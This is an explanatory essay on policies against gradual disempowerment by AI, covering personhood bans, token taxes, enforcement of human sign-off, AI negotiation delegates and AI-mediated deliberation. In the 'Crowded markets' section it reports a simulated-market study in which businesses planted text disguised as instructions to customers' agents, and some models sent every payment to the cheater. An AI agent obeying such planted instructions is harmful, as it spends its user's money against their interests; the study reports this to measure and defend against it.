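Restrictions on ownership are meant to keep wealth, and the influence it brings, in human hands. Several American states have begun with legal personhood, the status that lets an entity own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny this status to AI, along with animals and natural features such as rivers. House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient and barring them from owning property, running companies or marrying.

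These laws cost almost nothing now because hardly anyone wants to do business with an AI system that owns itself. That could change if AI-run businesses became cheaper than human-run ones. Customers would then pay more because of the restriction, and investors would lose potential profits.

The obvious way around a ban on AI personhood is to use a company, which is already a legal person. Its human owner could let an AI system choose the suppliers, investments and lobbyists, and sign whatever the system produced. The company would own everything, and in the United States it would have a right to political speech. The AI system would control money and political spending without owning anything, and the arrangement would be legal.

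Denying AI systems personhood is still useful because it means there is always a person or company to sue. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes that the law focus on power instead of personhood. It would treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, because of what these systems do. This would not make them legal persons or require anyone to decide whether they are conscious.

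A stricter rule could require a named human for every account that an AI system operates, make that person liable for its debts, and limit what the system may spend without approval. A firm could get around a $10,000 limit by splitting a $50,000 order into five. Money launderers split cash transactions in the same way to avoid bank reporting, which the United States has made a crime. A similar rule could work for AI spending, at least where the money passes through banks.

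Restricting AI in financial markets would be harder. Software has traded shares for decades, so a regulator would first have to explain how an AI trader differs from an ordinary algorithm. Traders could also move their business to an exchange in another country. Savers would bear part of the cost if trading became slower or more expensive.

### Taxing tokens

The most detailed proposal for taxing AI revenue is *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (March 2026), in which Irwin, Wu and Barez of Oxford call for research on a tax on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. AI companies already bill many customers by the token. With a 10% tax, a company would owe the government ten cents for each dollar's worth of tokens it sold.

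They start from the fact that governments rely heavily on taxing work. Irwin, Wu and Barez use a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most that labour taxes can raise, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of national income, and ε reflects how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives 40% of income, the maximum is about 46% of GDP. If capital's share rises to 90%, the maximum falls below 10%.

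The government would collect the token tax through cloud companies, whose computers run the models. This matters because AI companies could cheat by reporting fewer tokens than they sold. The cloud company would check the count in up to three stages:

1. It tries to verify the number of tokens from outside, without access to the model's inner workings.
2. If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. The idea comes from Norway's taxation of oil companies. If a typical request uses 2,000 tokens and the AI company reports 500, it pays for 2,000.
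3. If there is no reliable standard amount either, the AI company has to open the model to auditors.

Irwin, Wu and Barez admit that the first two stages are unsolved research problems, so for now an auditor would need the third stage, which companies resist to protect their trade secrets. A firm could also avoid the cloud by running a freely available model on its own computers. Governments might have to keep an international register of advanced chips to catch such firms.

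The tax would be due where the customer is billed, so an AI company couldn't avoid it by moving its servers to a tax haven, and countries without their own AI companies would still receive revenue. But the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its digital companies, and might do so again. Irwin, Wu and Barez suggest that groups of countries introduce the tax together, since a large market is harder to pressure.

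Even if it were enforced, the proposed tax might raise money but would do little to make firms keep their staff. To avoid discouraging investment, it would apply only to final consumption and not to services that one business sells to another. This seems to exempt much of the use that replaces workers. A student who chats with an AI tutor would pay, at least indirectly, while a factory that replaced its accountants with AI would not.

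A token tax would also raise little compared with the revenue lost when AI replaces workers. If a £500 AI service replaces an accountant earning £50,000, the British government loses about £10,500 a year in income tax and national insurance. Even without the exemption for businesses, a 10% token tax on the service would raise only £50. Replacing the lost revenue from that tax alone would require a rate of about 2,100%. The firm's savings would become profits, which the government can tax, or lower prices, which leave customers with more to spend on other things. Ordinary taxes on profits and consumption would therefore probably have to replace most of the lost revenue.

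Falling prices would make this worse. Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a tax that is a percentage of the token price, so the tax on each token would halve if a company halved its price. They prefer a token tax to one on computing operations because a company that learns to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the computation would pay half as much computing tax but the same token tax. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but it is true of a percentage tax only if the price stays the same.

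### A state that lives on AI revenue

Irwin, Wu and Barez cite gradual disempowerment as a reason for governments to pass the tax early, so that citizens secure their share while the state still needs them. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they point to countries that depend on oil, but they overstate the case by writing that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich, but their citizens have little say over the government, so the two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment than of poverty.

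An early tax would help with the timing but would not remove the shifted burden, and collecting it through cloud companies adds a further risk. If three or four companies collected a third of the budget, they could threaten to leave and the government would have to take the threat seriously, whereas millions of workers can't easily agree to stop paying income tax.

How the government spends the money therefore matters as much as how it raises it. If it pays people to teach, nurse, judge and serve in the army, it still needs their cooperation, and they can refuse an order. If it instead pays everyone to stay at home, they keep their votes but lose the power to withhold their work. But subsidised jobs preserve influence only if the work matters, because a government can ignore a strike by people whose jobs exist only to keep them busy.

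Critics fear that the tax would hold back innovation, and Irwin, Wu and Barez reply that it could be designed to start only when AI profits or growth reach a very high level. A parliament could pass such a law now, but the companies would then have years to lobby for a higher trigger, and they would be richest just before the tax was due. The AI Act's oversight duty had a fixed start date, and the EU still changed that date in the final week.

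### Norms and cultural policy

Cultural norms limit AI through disapproval. Readers might refuse to buy novels by AI, or voters might punish a politician who lets AI write the law. Norms work without inspectors and can reach private choices that laws can't, but people who follow them give up something cheap or convenient. They are easiest to break in secret, because a reader who would never knowingly buy an AI novel can't tell whether AI wrote the one in the shop. Norms also change under pressure, and companies that sell AI companions have a strong incentive to make using them seem normal.

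*Memetic Capture* proposes backing such norms with law. Permanent citizens' assemblies, with members chosen by lot, would set binding priorities for AI in culture, and regulators would have to turn these into rules. For instance, AI companies in the creative industries might have to share licensing revenue with human artists. AI companions would have to disclose that they are AI and could not be designed to exploit people's need for company. Developers would need approval before releasing a new class of cultural AI, and would have to show that it was safe.

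The case for acting in advance is that culture shapes what people want. People whose tastes have adapted to AI-made culture may not feel that anything is missing, so waiting for complaints would be a mistake. The argument is good, but it also applies to the members of the assemblies, who have lived with recommendation algorithms for years.

The assemblies would guarantee seats to cultural communities according to their "cultural stake", and someone would have to decide how large each community's stake is. Requiring approval before release would also give public bodies considerable power over which tools people may use to write, sing or argue, and a government could use that power to silence critics.

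One proposed safeguard is poorly suited to gradual decline. A review would begin if any part of the proposal's index of cultural influence fell by more than a set number of points within 12 months. If the limit were five points, a part could fall by four points a year for a decade, losing 40 points in total, without starting a review. The proposal also includes fixed warning levels at which assemblies would reconsider their priorities, and these seem more important than the annual test when the decline is slow.

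Culture also crosses borders easily, so a country with strict rules may import what it has banned its own companies from making. *Memetic Capture* proposes an international body through which countries would recognise one another's standards and give compliant AI systems access to a common market.

### When a fine stops working

Suppose two competing firms, Cedar and Rowan, use AI to draft decisions, and the law requires a human to sign off on each one. If both firms obey the law, each earns £10 million. A firm that drops sign-off saves £2 million and works faster, which costs its rival £3 million in lost business.

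| | Rowan keeps sign-off | Rowan drops sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar keeps sign-off | 10 each | Cedar 7, Rowan 12 |
| Cedar drops sign-off | Cedar 12, Rowan 7 | 9 each |

Cedar and Rowan each earn 2 more by dropping sign-off, whatever the other does. Without enforcement, both drop it and earn 9 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept it.

A fine can prevent this. If a firm that drops sign-off has a one-in-four chance of being caught and the fine is 12, the expected fine is 3, which is more than the 2 the firm would gain. Both firms therefore keep their human reviewers. They should welcome the law, because each earns 1 more with it than without it.

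Now suppose the AI systems improve, and dropping sign-off gains a firm 6 while still costing its rival 3. The expected fine of 3 no longer deters anyone. To deter firms again, the government would have to raise the fine above 24 or catch more than half of offenders.

The firms would now rather have no law, because each earns 10 + 6 − 3, or 13, if both drop sign-off and there is no fine. This gives them a common interest in lobbying against the law. But if the loss to the rival grew from 3 to 9, each firm would earn only 7 when both dropped sign-off, and both would still want the law. Whether industry resists a limit may therefore depend on how much of AI's benefit is new value and how much is business taken from competitors.

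Linking fines to a firm's size helps only partly. Under the AI Act, a large company that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. If one offender in four were caught and paid the maximum, the expected fine would be 0.75% of turnover. A bank that could save 2% of turnover by dropping meaningful review would still have an incentive to do so, unless it also feared bad publicity or an order to stop using the system.

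Regulators can also reduce what firms gain by dropping sign-off. If firms had to review only the most consequential tenth of their decisions, dropping sign-off might gain them 1 instead of 6, and the old fine would again be enough to deter them. People would then have no say in the other nine-tenths, so it would matter a lot who chose which decisions to review.

The problem is harder between countries. Suppose Cedar and Rowan are states, and each gains 2 by letting its firms drop the sign-off rule, whatever the other does. No world government can fine them, but other countries could refuse to trade with a state that drops the rule. If access to each of their markets is worth 1.5 to that state, two countries can deter it by refusing to trade. Once AI's advantage grows to 6, deterrence takes five countries. The countries that refuse to trade also lose business, so each has a reason to leave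 enforcement to the others.

Kulveit and colleagues expect this competition to undermine limits that only some countries adopt. The EU is the main counterexample, since it has passed strict digital laws despite American opposition and foreign companies still want to sell there. But it has postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, partly for the sake of competitiveness, which suggests that this pressure affects even a very large market.

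### Stopgaps or foundations?

For these reasons, Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI will mostly be stopgaps. In the list of research projects, Douglas calls red tape against gradual disempowerment "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term". Douglas sees the practical task as finding barriers that are useful, feasible and simple enough for governments to work with.

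In the sign-off example, a stopgap rule would last a little over two years if AI's advantage started at 2 and grew by 20% a year, because the advantage would then exceed the expected fine of 3. If inspectors caught half of the offenders instead of a quarter, the expected fine would double to 6 and the rule would last about six years. The growth rate is invented, and nobody has measured the real one for any important decision. A limit could last indefinitely in a field where AI's advantage levelled off.

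Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues give a reason to value early rules more highly. They argue that regulators mostly deal with AI once it is in use, when design choices have already spread through society and are hard to reverse. For example, a hospital that builds its records, staffing and training around human review can keep that review fairly cheaply, but one that dismissed its reviewers ten years ago would have to find and train new ones, and might have no one left to teach them.

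The SCHUFA ruling also supports acting early. The EU wrote its restriction on automated decisions before today's chatbots existed, and judges later applied it to an arrangement that a narrower reading would have allowed. Early laws give courts a basis for later rulings, but legislators can repeal a law much faster than they created it, especially if the people it protects have lost influence in the meantime.

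A rule is more likely to last if it gives people with some power a reason to defend it. Artists who receive licensing revenue will fight to keep it, and nurses or judges whose jobs the law protects will fight to keep that protection. Licensed professions have defended their privileges for generations, sometimes at the public's expense. An oversight duty that only creates paperwork will have few defenders when a government proposes to delay it. Voters and workers are also in a better position to demand such rules now than they would be after the changes the rules are meant to prevent.

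## Can AI tools help people bargain and decide together?

Limits on AI restrain whoever is gaining influence, but they don't help anyone else get what they want. Kulveit and colleagues therefore also propose tools for people, such as AI delegates, better forecasts and new methods of bargaining. Douglas thinks that frictionless trade between well-aligned delegates would greatly reduce many of the dangers from AI. Some large companies already use similar tools. Walmart, for example, uses AI agents from a firm called Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 2026).

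### What a delegate has to do

A delegate that bargains for someone has four jobs:

1. *Learn what the person wants.* The delegate interviews its user, and may also read their past messages or purchases. It needs to know their limits as well as their wishes, such as the lowest price they would take for a bicycle.
2. *Negotiate.* It finds other parties, who may have delegates too, and exchanges offers with them.
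3. *Commit.* It accepts a deal, either within limits that the user has already set or after asking for approval.
4. *Let the person check.* The user sees what the delegate agreed to, and can correct its picture of them before it acts again.

The whole sequence depends on the delegate doing what its user intends. Cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can reach and keep mutually beneficial outcomes, has long included negotiation between artificial agents.

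Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial of the first three steps with real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee had a budget of $100. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without asking for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person. Employees could not correct their agents along the way, and one ended up with a snowboard identical to the one they already owned.

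### Do people with stronger models get better terms?

Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel, and only one run counted. It told the employees which one, and how the runs differed, only at the end. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. This let the researchers compare prices for the same item with different models on each side.

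Sellers with Opus got $2.68 more per item on average, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so each difference was about a fifth of a typical price. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65 and a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

The people with the weaker model didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. This is a problem for the fourth step, because a seller can check the price of a bicycle but not the price a better agent would have got.

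The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic sells the model that won. Liang and Xu ran a broader test with 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a buyer who knew how well a product was likely to sell negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller who didn't. Each round of delay reduced the deal's value.

Stronger models were more reliable. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6%, and the strongest group never. But strength did not reliably predict who got the larger share. Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen, kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to the other companies' strongest models. Among models from the same company, though, the stronger one tended to get a larger share. When a buyer switched from GPT-5.2 to the weaker GPT-5-mini, its share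 fell from 37.9% to 35.2%.

Instructions about patience mattered far more, accounting for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment was designed to produce. Someone who urgently needs cash could therefore tell their delegate to bargain as if they were in no hurry. However, each side in the experiment knew how patient the other's instructions were. In a real market, a delegate might be bluffing, and experienced opponents would learn to doubt its apparent patience.

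Skill at writing instructions could also become a source of inequality. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for AI agents that bought and sold on their behalf. Results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, and they varied with who had written the instructions. Imas, Lee and Misra call this skill "machine fluency" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Agentic interactions*, 2025). In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 286 people wrote instructions for agents that then held more than 180,000 negotiations, and found that the strategy in the instructions also mattered.

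At Anthropic, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for higher asking prices. One possible explanation is that the employees mostly told their agents what manner to adopt, such as friendly or tough, while the competitors designed a strategy.

A rich person or company could buy the best model and hire an expert to instruct it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies: free basic agents, and a system of credentials that would match agents with others of similar ability. It says an easy solution is unlikely. Matching would work for people trading second-hand bicycles, but it would do little for a tenant with a basic agent when every landlord in town has an excellent one. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) adds that patterns of use will be much harder to change once established.

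Still, AI delegates should be compared with how people bargain today. A landlord may already have a lawyer while the tenant has nobody, so even a mediocre delegate could narrow the gap. Agents could also reduce online platforms' power over their users, for instance by comparing offers across several platforms. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, argues that much depends on whether agents work across platforms or inside a single one. For example, an agent that a shop supplies to its customers is unlikely to send them to a competitor.

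### Crowded markets

Most negotiation experiments involve two parties who have already found each other. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents first had to find a business. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers looked for restaurants or building contractors among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. Each customer's agent searched a directory, asked questions, received offers and paid.

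An order counted as worth twice its usual price if it met all of the customer's requirements, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the food a customer wants usually costs $20. An agent that gets it for $18 from a restaurant with the required outdoor seating earns its customer $40 − $18, or $22. If the restaurant has no outdoor seating, the customer loses $18.

The best models came close to the ideal result when the researchers gave them the three most suitable businesses. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, especially when the search returned more results. When the number of restaurant search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

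All the models also accepted offers far too quickly. They chose the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. A restaurant in this market would gain more from answering quickly than from cooking better or charging less. Models released after these 2025 ones may compare offers more carefully. The market could also hold all offers for a minute and deliver them together, so that speed wouldn't matter.

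A rule of this kind is a simple case of what Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) call for in a position paper on mediation between AI agents. They model agent design as a game in which each owner builds an agent to serve only that owner, and show that the outcome can be bad for everyone. If all restaurants pay for faster replies, none gains an advantage and customers still get the wrong meal.

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses cheat, with invented awards, false reviews and text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and some small, freely available models often sent every payment to the cheating business when they encountered the disguised instructions. People who rely on a cheap agent could therefore get worse terms from honest sellers and be cheated more often by dishonest ones.

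However, better agents also benefit people other than their users. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different, private amount to each player. In one game, an AI adviser suggested moves. In another, an AI coach commented on the player's own plan. In a third, an AI delegate could make the move for the player, who could not veto it.

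Groups with access to the delegate captured about 62% of the possible gains, compared with 54% for unaided groups in an earlier study. Roughly half of the improvement went to people who weren't using the delegate, because it made offers that were good for others too. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the gain was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Participants preferred the adviser, which left them in control, so many people may not use a delegate even if it would earn them more.

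### The data centre at night

The larger hope is that delegates will enable agreements that nobody bothers to negotiate today. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately. In practice, finding everyone affected, agreeing terms and enforcing them often costs more than the agreement is worth. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British funding agency ARIA, writes that AI is making these costs collapse. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* describes what people could do if that happened.

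Suppose a data centre earns $150 by running overnight, and the noise costs each of 200 residents $1, or $200 in total. The law allows the noise, but the residents could pay the data centre to stop, which would leave everyone together $50 better off. If meetings, letters and lawyers cost each resident $0.50, bargaining would cost $100, more than the deal would gain. With AI delegates that cost $0.01 per resident, bargaining would cost $2, leaving a gain of $48.

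The table assumes that each resident would pay the data centre 0.85 per night.

| | No deal | Residents bargain themselves | Delegates bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre receives | 150 | 170 | 170 |
| Cost of noise to residents | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Residents pay | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Cost of bargaining | 0 | 100 | 2 |
| Total for everyone | −50 | −100 | −2 |

With delegates, the data centre gains 20 and each resident loses 0.86 a night instead of 1. Easier bargaining has made everyone better off, but the residents together still pay 172 a night for quiet. If the law had given them a right to quiet, the data centre would have had to pay them at least 200 a night to run. That is more than it earns, so the residents would have had quiet without paying. Krier accepts that bargaining can't settle who should hold such rights initially, and leaves that to existing law and democratic politics.

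Easier communication also doesn't make people honest. Any resident can claim to sleep soundly and let the neighbours pay. If 23 people do this, the other 177 still raise 150.45, just enough for the data centre to accept, but a 24th refusal ends the deal. The contract could take effect only if all 200 sign, but then one person who truly doesn't mind the noise can block it. The data centre may also be bluffing. Once residents' delegates can raise 170 in a second, a firm with no use for a night shift has a reason to announce one so that residents will pay to stop it.

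Krier discusses a similar problem, in which a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street. The owners could form a club, privately tell its software the least they would accept, and make the developer a single offer at one common price. Krier argues that honesty is then each owner's best strategy, since an exaggerated figure could prevent the deal and wouldn't raise that owner's share. This is only partly right, because if the price has to satisfy the most reluctant owner, that owner's figure sets it, and an owner can get more by exaggerating.

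Krier would also charge owners a tax on whatever value they claim, which would discourage absurd demands. But in 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no voluntary scheme without outside money can generally guarantee every worthwhile trade. So some good deals will still fail even if delegates make negotiating almost effortless.

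### When residents have nothing to offer

Now suppose that the residents have lost their jobs to automation, and each can spare only 0.30 a night. The noise bothers them as much as before. After paying for their delegates, they can offer 58 in total, but the data centre turns down anything below 150. The delegates work as intended, but the bargaining makes no difference, and the residents lose comfort worth 200 a night.

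A legal right to quiet would help, but perhaps not for long. The data centre could offer each resident 0.70 a night to give up that right, spending 140 and keeping 10. A resident with a salary would refuse, because the noise costs them 1. Someone who is behind on the rent might accept. Krier gives the example of a poor farmer who needs cash now and so sells a factory the right to pollute.

Krier's remedies include publicly funded agents, modelled on public defenders, and vouchers for computing power. These would give poor people competent representation, but would not give them anything to bargain with. For matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier proposes that delegates cast equal votes instead of bidding money. In the example, the residents would have 200 votes against the data centre's owner.

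Votes, however, work only if a government counts them and enforces the result, so voting again relies on the state. Krier acknowledges that a government can break its own bargains because no higher authority can enforce them, and hopes that public records and automated audits will make doing so more politically damaging. The damage is serious only where officials still have some reason to fear the public.

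Delegates would therefore help most while people still have wages, votes and work to withhold but make too little use of them because organising is hard. Krier imagines 10,000 residents instantly forming a coalition against a factory. Workers' delegates could organise a strike in the same way, as long as the employer still needed workers.

### The Habermas Machine

Money is a poor way to settle many public questions, such as the voting age. For these, researchers have built AI that helps people discuss an issue and find a shared position. Without such tools, the process can be slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the American system for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and other members of the public helped redesign it, and the new rules won wide praise, but the process took 20 years.

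*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports the best-known experiment, in which a team at Google DeepMind tested the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The 5,734 participants worked in small groups, and each group took about 15 minutes per question.

Each participant first wrote a paragraph giving their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many group statements (32, for example). A second model used each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The software combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes and showed the group the leading statements. Participants ranked these themselves, wrote criticisms of the winner, and ranked revised statements. Finally, they chose between the first winner and the revised one.

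The system combined rankings using the Schulze method, which compares the options in pairs and gives larger majorities more weight when the results form a cycle. The preferences of the committee that had to choose between a library, a clinic and a sports hall formed such a cycle. The Schulze method would eliminate the hall, which lost to the clinic by four votes to one, and leave the library and the clinic tied.

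People preferred the AI statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were less divided afterwards. Differences also narrowed on some topics in a demographically representative sample of British people.

A preference of 56% is modest, and the AI's greater advantage was probably speed, since it wrote in seconds what took human mediators several minutes. The experiment also measured whether people liked a statement, not whether it would make a good decision. The residents and the data centre's owner might all endorse a sentence about balancing local wellbeing with economic need, even if it did nothing to reduce the noise.

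*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports a related criticism by Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise agreement may work against deliberation, and that Habermas never treated consensus as a goal to steer discussion towards. Sometimes everyone is better off when a minority with a good argument refuses to agree.

Governments have more experience with simpler tools. Taiwan used Pol.is in 2015 to consult the public about rules for Uber. People on Pol.is submit short statements and vote on one another's. The software groups people who vote alike and identifies statements that appeal across the groups. Pol.is handles large numbers of people well, but it works mainly from votes and can miss people's reasons for them.

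### Delegates that deliberate

In all these systems, people still have to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI delegate does this for each user. The delegate interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, and can then join discussions that the user may not know about. In each discussion, it writes an opinion for the user, may propose a group statement, and ranks the statements proposed by all the delegates. The site uses the Schulze method to choose a winning statement from these rankings. By May 2026, it had hosted 140 discussions with 159 delegates.

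The delegates' opinions were suspiciously alike. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. Opinions that delegates wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, and those written after an interview about the specific topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that delegates wrote on their own began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive.

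The most likely explanation is that the delegates were partly giving the language model's standard view of the subject. A council that counted 54 such opinions could mistake them for the views of 54 residents. However, only 33 opinions came from interviews about the topic, and people who complete an interview may already have more unusual views.

Users can correct anything their delegate writes, and each week the site emails them the action most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through the site's own delegates, only eight had revised one. The rest may have been satisfied, or they may not have noticed their delegate serving them poorly, which the *Project Deal* results suggest can happen. A correction also changes only the delegate's future actions, so its earlier mistakes stay in the record unless the user finds them one by one.

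Low and colleagues then compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two AI judges to score the results from ten discussions. The website's method produced the statements that best matched the delegates' views, but they were vague, scoring around 2 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 from one judge and 2.9 from the other. The judges also disagreed about whether its statements represented the group. One preferred them to an ordinary summary in 26% of clear comparisons and the other in 87%, so we can't yet tell from these measures which method is fairest.

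When people send delegates, they may also miss the chance to change their minds. Discussion is supposed to change minds as well as count opinions, and in the Habermas Machine experiment it did. On Habermolt, most users are absent while their delegates talk. They might reconsider after reading the winning statement, but there is no way yet to tell from the website whether they do.

### Who controls the mediator?

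An AI mediator has the same power over the agenda as the system that shortlisted the library and the clinic, because a statement that the first model never drafts can't win, however fairly the software counts the votes. If the data centre's owner also supplied the model, the model might never draft "close at 10 pm", and the participants wouldn't know.

Tessler and colleagues suggest building fairness into each part of the system. The voting rule is easy to inspect and change because it is a published procedure. The two language models are harder to inspect and change, so Tessler and colleagues want tools to examine the models' internal workings and continuously monitor what they do. Douglas's list of hoped-for technologies includes "provable neutrality", but mediators built on language models cannot yet provide it.

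Designing even an honest AI mediator involves choices about values. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine could favour either the statement with the highest average support or the one that most satisfied the unhappiest person. The 2024 system first weighted majority and minority views proportionally, then gave minorities extra weight after processing participants' criticisms. The participants hadn't chosen this extra weighting, which some people would welcome and others would call unfair.

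Some practical checks don't require proof that the mediator is neutral. The parties could choose a mediator jointly, as they often do with human ones. They could run mediators from two companies on the same opinions and compare the drafts, although models trained on similar text may share blind spots. Letting participants add their own statements to the ballot, as delegates can on Habermolt, would weaken the mediator's control of the agenda.

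### Forecasts and secrets

Kulveit and colleagues also want better tools for predicting the consequences of decisions. Existing tools include Metaculus, a website where thousands of people publish probabilities for future events, and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay, say, £1 if an event happens. A price of 60p suggests a probability of about 60%.

A *conditional prediction market* estimates what would follow from a decision. Suppose traders can buy a contract that pays £1 if hospital admissions in the town rise next year, but all trades in it are cancelled unless the council allows night operation. A second contract pays out on the same terms but applies only if the council forbids night operation. If the first costs 60p and the second 40p, the prices appear to show that the noise from night operation makes a rise 20 percentage points more likely.

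But traders may also expect the council to allow the noise only if the town is short of money, and poverty raises admissions by itself, so part of the 20 points would come from poverty. Deciding a few cases by lottery would remove this distortion, but few councils would want to explain that to voters. A company that profits from the decision might also buy contracts to move the price. Other traders can make money by betting against it, if enough of them notice.

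Small conditional markets already operate, and some blockchain organisations use them to choose between proposals. Using them to steer public policy is still mostly an idea. The markets would help people see the likely effects of a decision, but people would still have to decide whether they want those effects, such as a town that is richer but noisier.

Bargainers also need to keep some information secret. If the data centre's operator learned that each resident would pay up to 0.99 for quiet, it could ask for 0.98 instead of 0.85. Krier suggests building delegates on two existing techniques. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove a fact without revealing anything else. For instance, residents could prove that they live within 500 metres of the data centre without giving their address. *Differential privacy* adds random errors to published totals so that nobody can work out an individual's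 answer. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census.

These techniques are largely untested with delegates that chat freely. Anthropic warns that other parties might trick an agent into revealing information it should keep private. The delegate, and perhaps the company that runs it, would still know the user's limits. And no proof can establish how much a noise bothers someone, so privacy also protects people who lie about it.

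### Would more direct democracy be safer?

Delegates that represent people continuously could also vote on their behalf continuously. Krier imagines citizens' delegates taking part in policy all the time instead of every few years. Kulveit and colleagues' warning about direct democracy applies here, because a state governed this way would also follow whatever is influencing its citizens.

Suppose 55% of voters support a law, and a false story turns a tenth of the electorate against it for three weeks. If the next election is two years away, most of those voters will have forgotten the story by then. Under continuous voting, support falls to 45% and the delegates repeal the law within days. Requiring a second vote six months later would prevent the repeal.

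A delay does not help with slow changes, which worry Kulveit and colleagues more. If AI companions and AI-made entertainment gradually change what people want over ten years, both votes will reflect that change. An ordinary election will reflect it too, so this is a weaker argument against direct democracy in particular than it first appears. A good delegate might offer some protection by warning its user about false claims, much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that the restaurant awards were invented.

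If thousands of delegates run on one model and write opinions as alike as those on Habermolt, the model's developer could also shift what they say with a single update, without persuading any citizens. Since few users correct their delegates, the change could pass unnoticed. Interviewing each citizen about the topic before every binding vote would make this harder, but it would also bring back much of the work that delegates were supposed to save. At 15 minutes per interview, 100 decisions a year would take each citizen 25 hours.

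## What would it mean to align a whole society of people and AI systems?

Kulveit and colleagues say a clear goal is missing, and without one, indicators, limits and tools are hard to use. Suppose an indicator shows that AI drafts 90% of a country's laws. Whether this is a problem depends on what part people ought to play in lawmaking, which the indicator doesn't show. Legislators would also need to know what that part is to decide where to set a limit.

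System-wide alignment, also called "ecosystem alignment", falls between alignment research, most of which concerns one AI system at a time, and institutional design, which has traditionally assumed that every official and judge is human. Neither field covers a ministry where one AI system drafts policy, another reviews it, and citizens ask a third what to think of it. It is also hard to say what it means for something as large as an economy to serve individuals, who are used to judging smaller things.

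*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including gradual disempowerment, for adding social domains to the discussion of AI risk but leaving them underdeveloped. The criticism is fair for ecosystem alignment, which gets a single paragraph in the 2025 paper. Few people are working to fill this gap. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* estimates that the field has the equivalent of five to ten full-time researchers.

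### People shape institutions, and institutions shape people

Douglas summarises the problem as having to align civilisation before it becomes much more powerful and stops needing us. This is difficult because people shape civilisation and are also shaped by it. Someone who thinks only about the whole may conclude that we can't lose control of civilisation because we are the civilisation. A focus only on individuals leads to proposals to give them more power, for example through stronger democracy, but what people vote for depends partly on the schools, media and laws they grew up with, and they sometimes vote against their own long-term interests. Healthy democracies have constitutions and courts as well as citizens who want them.

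Douglas therefore thinks that people must also fit their civilisation, though he admits that this may sound like totalitarian brainwashing. He hopes for a "friendly Leviathan" that is neither too strong nor absent. "Leviathan" is Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state.

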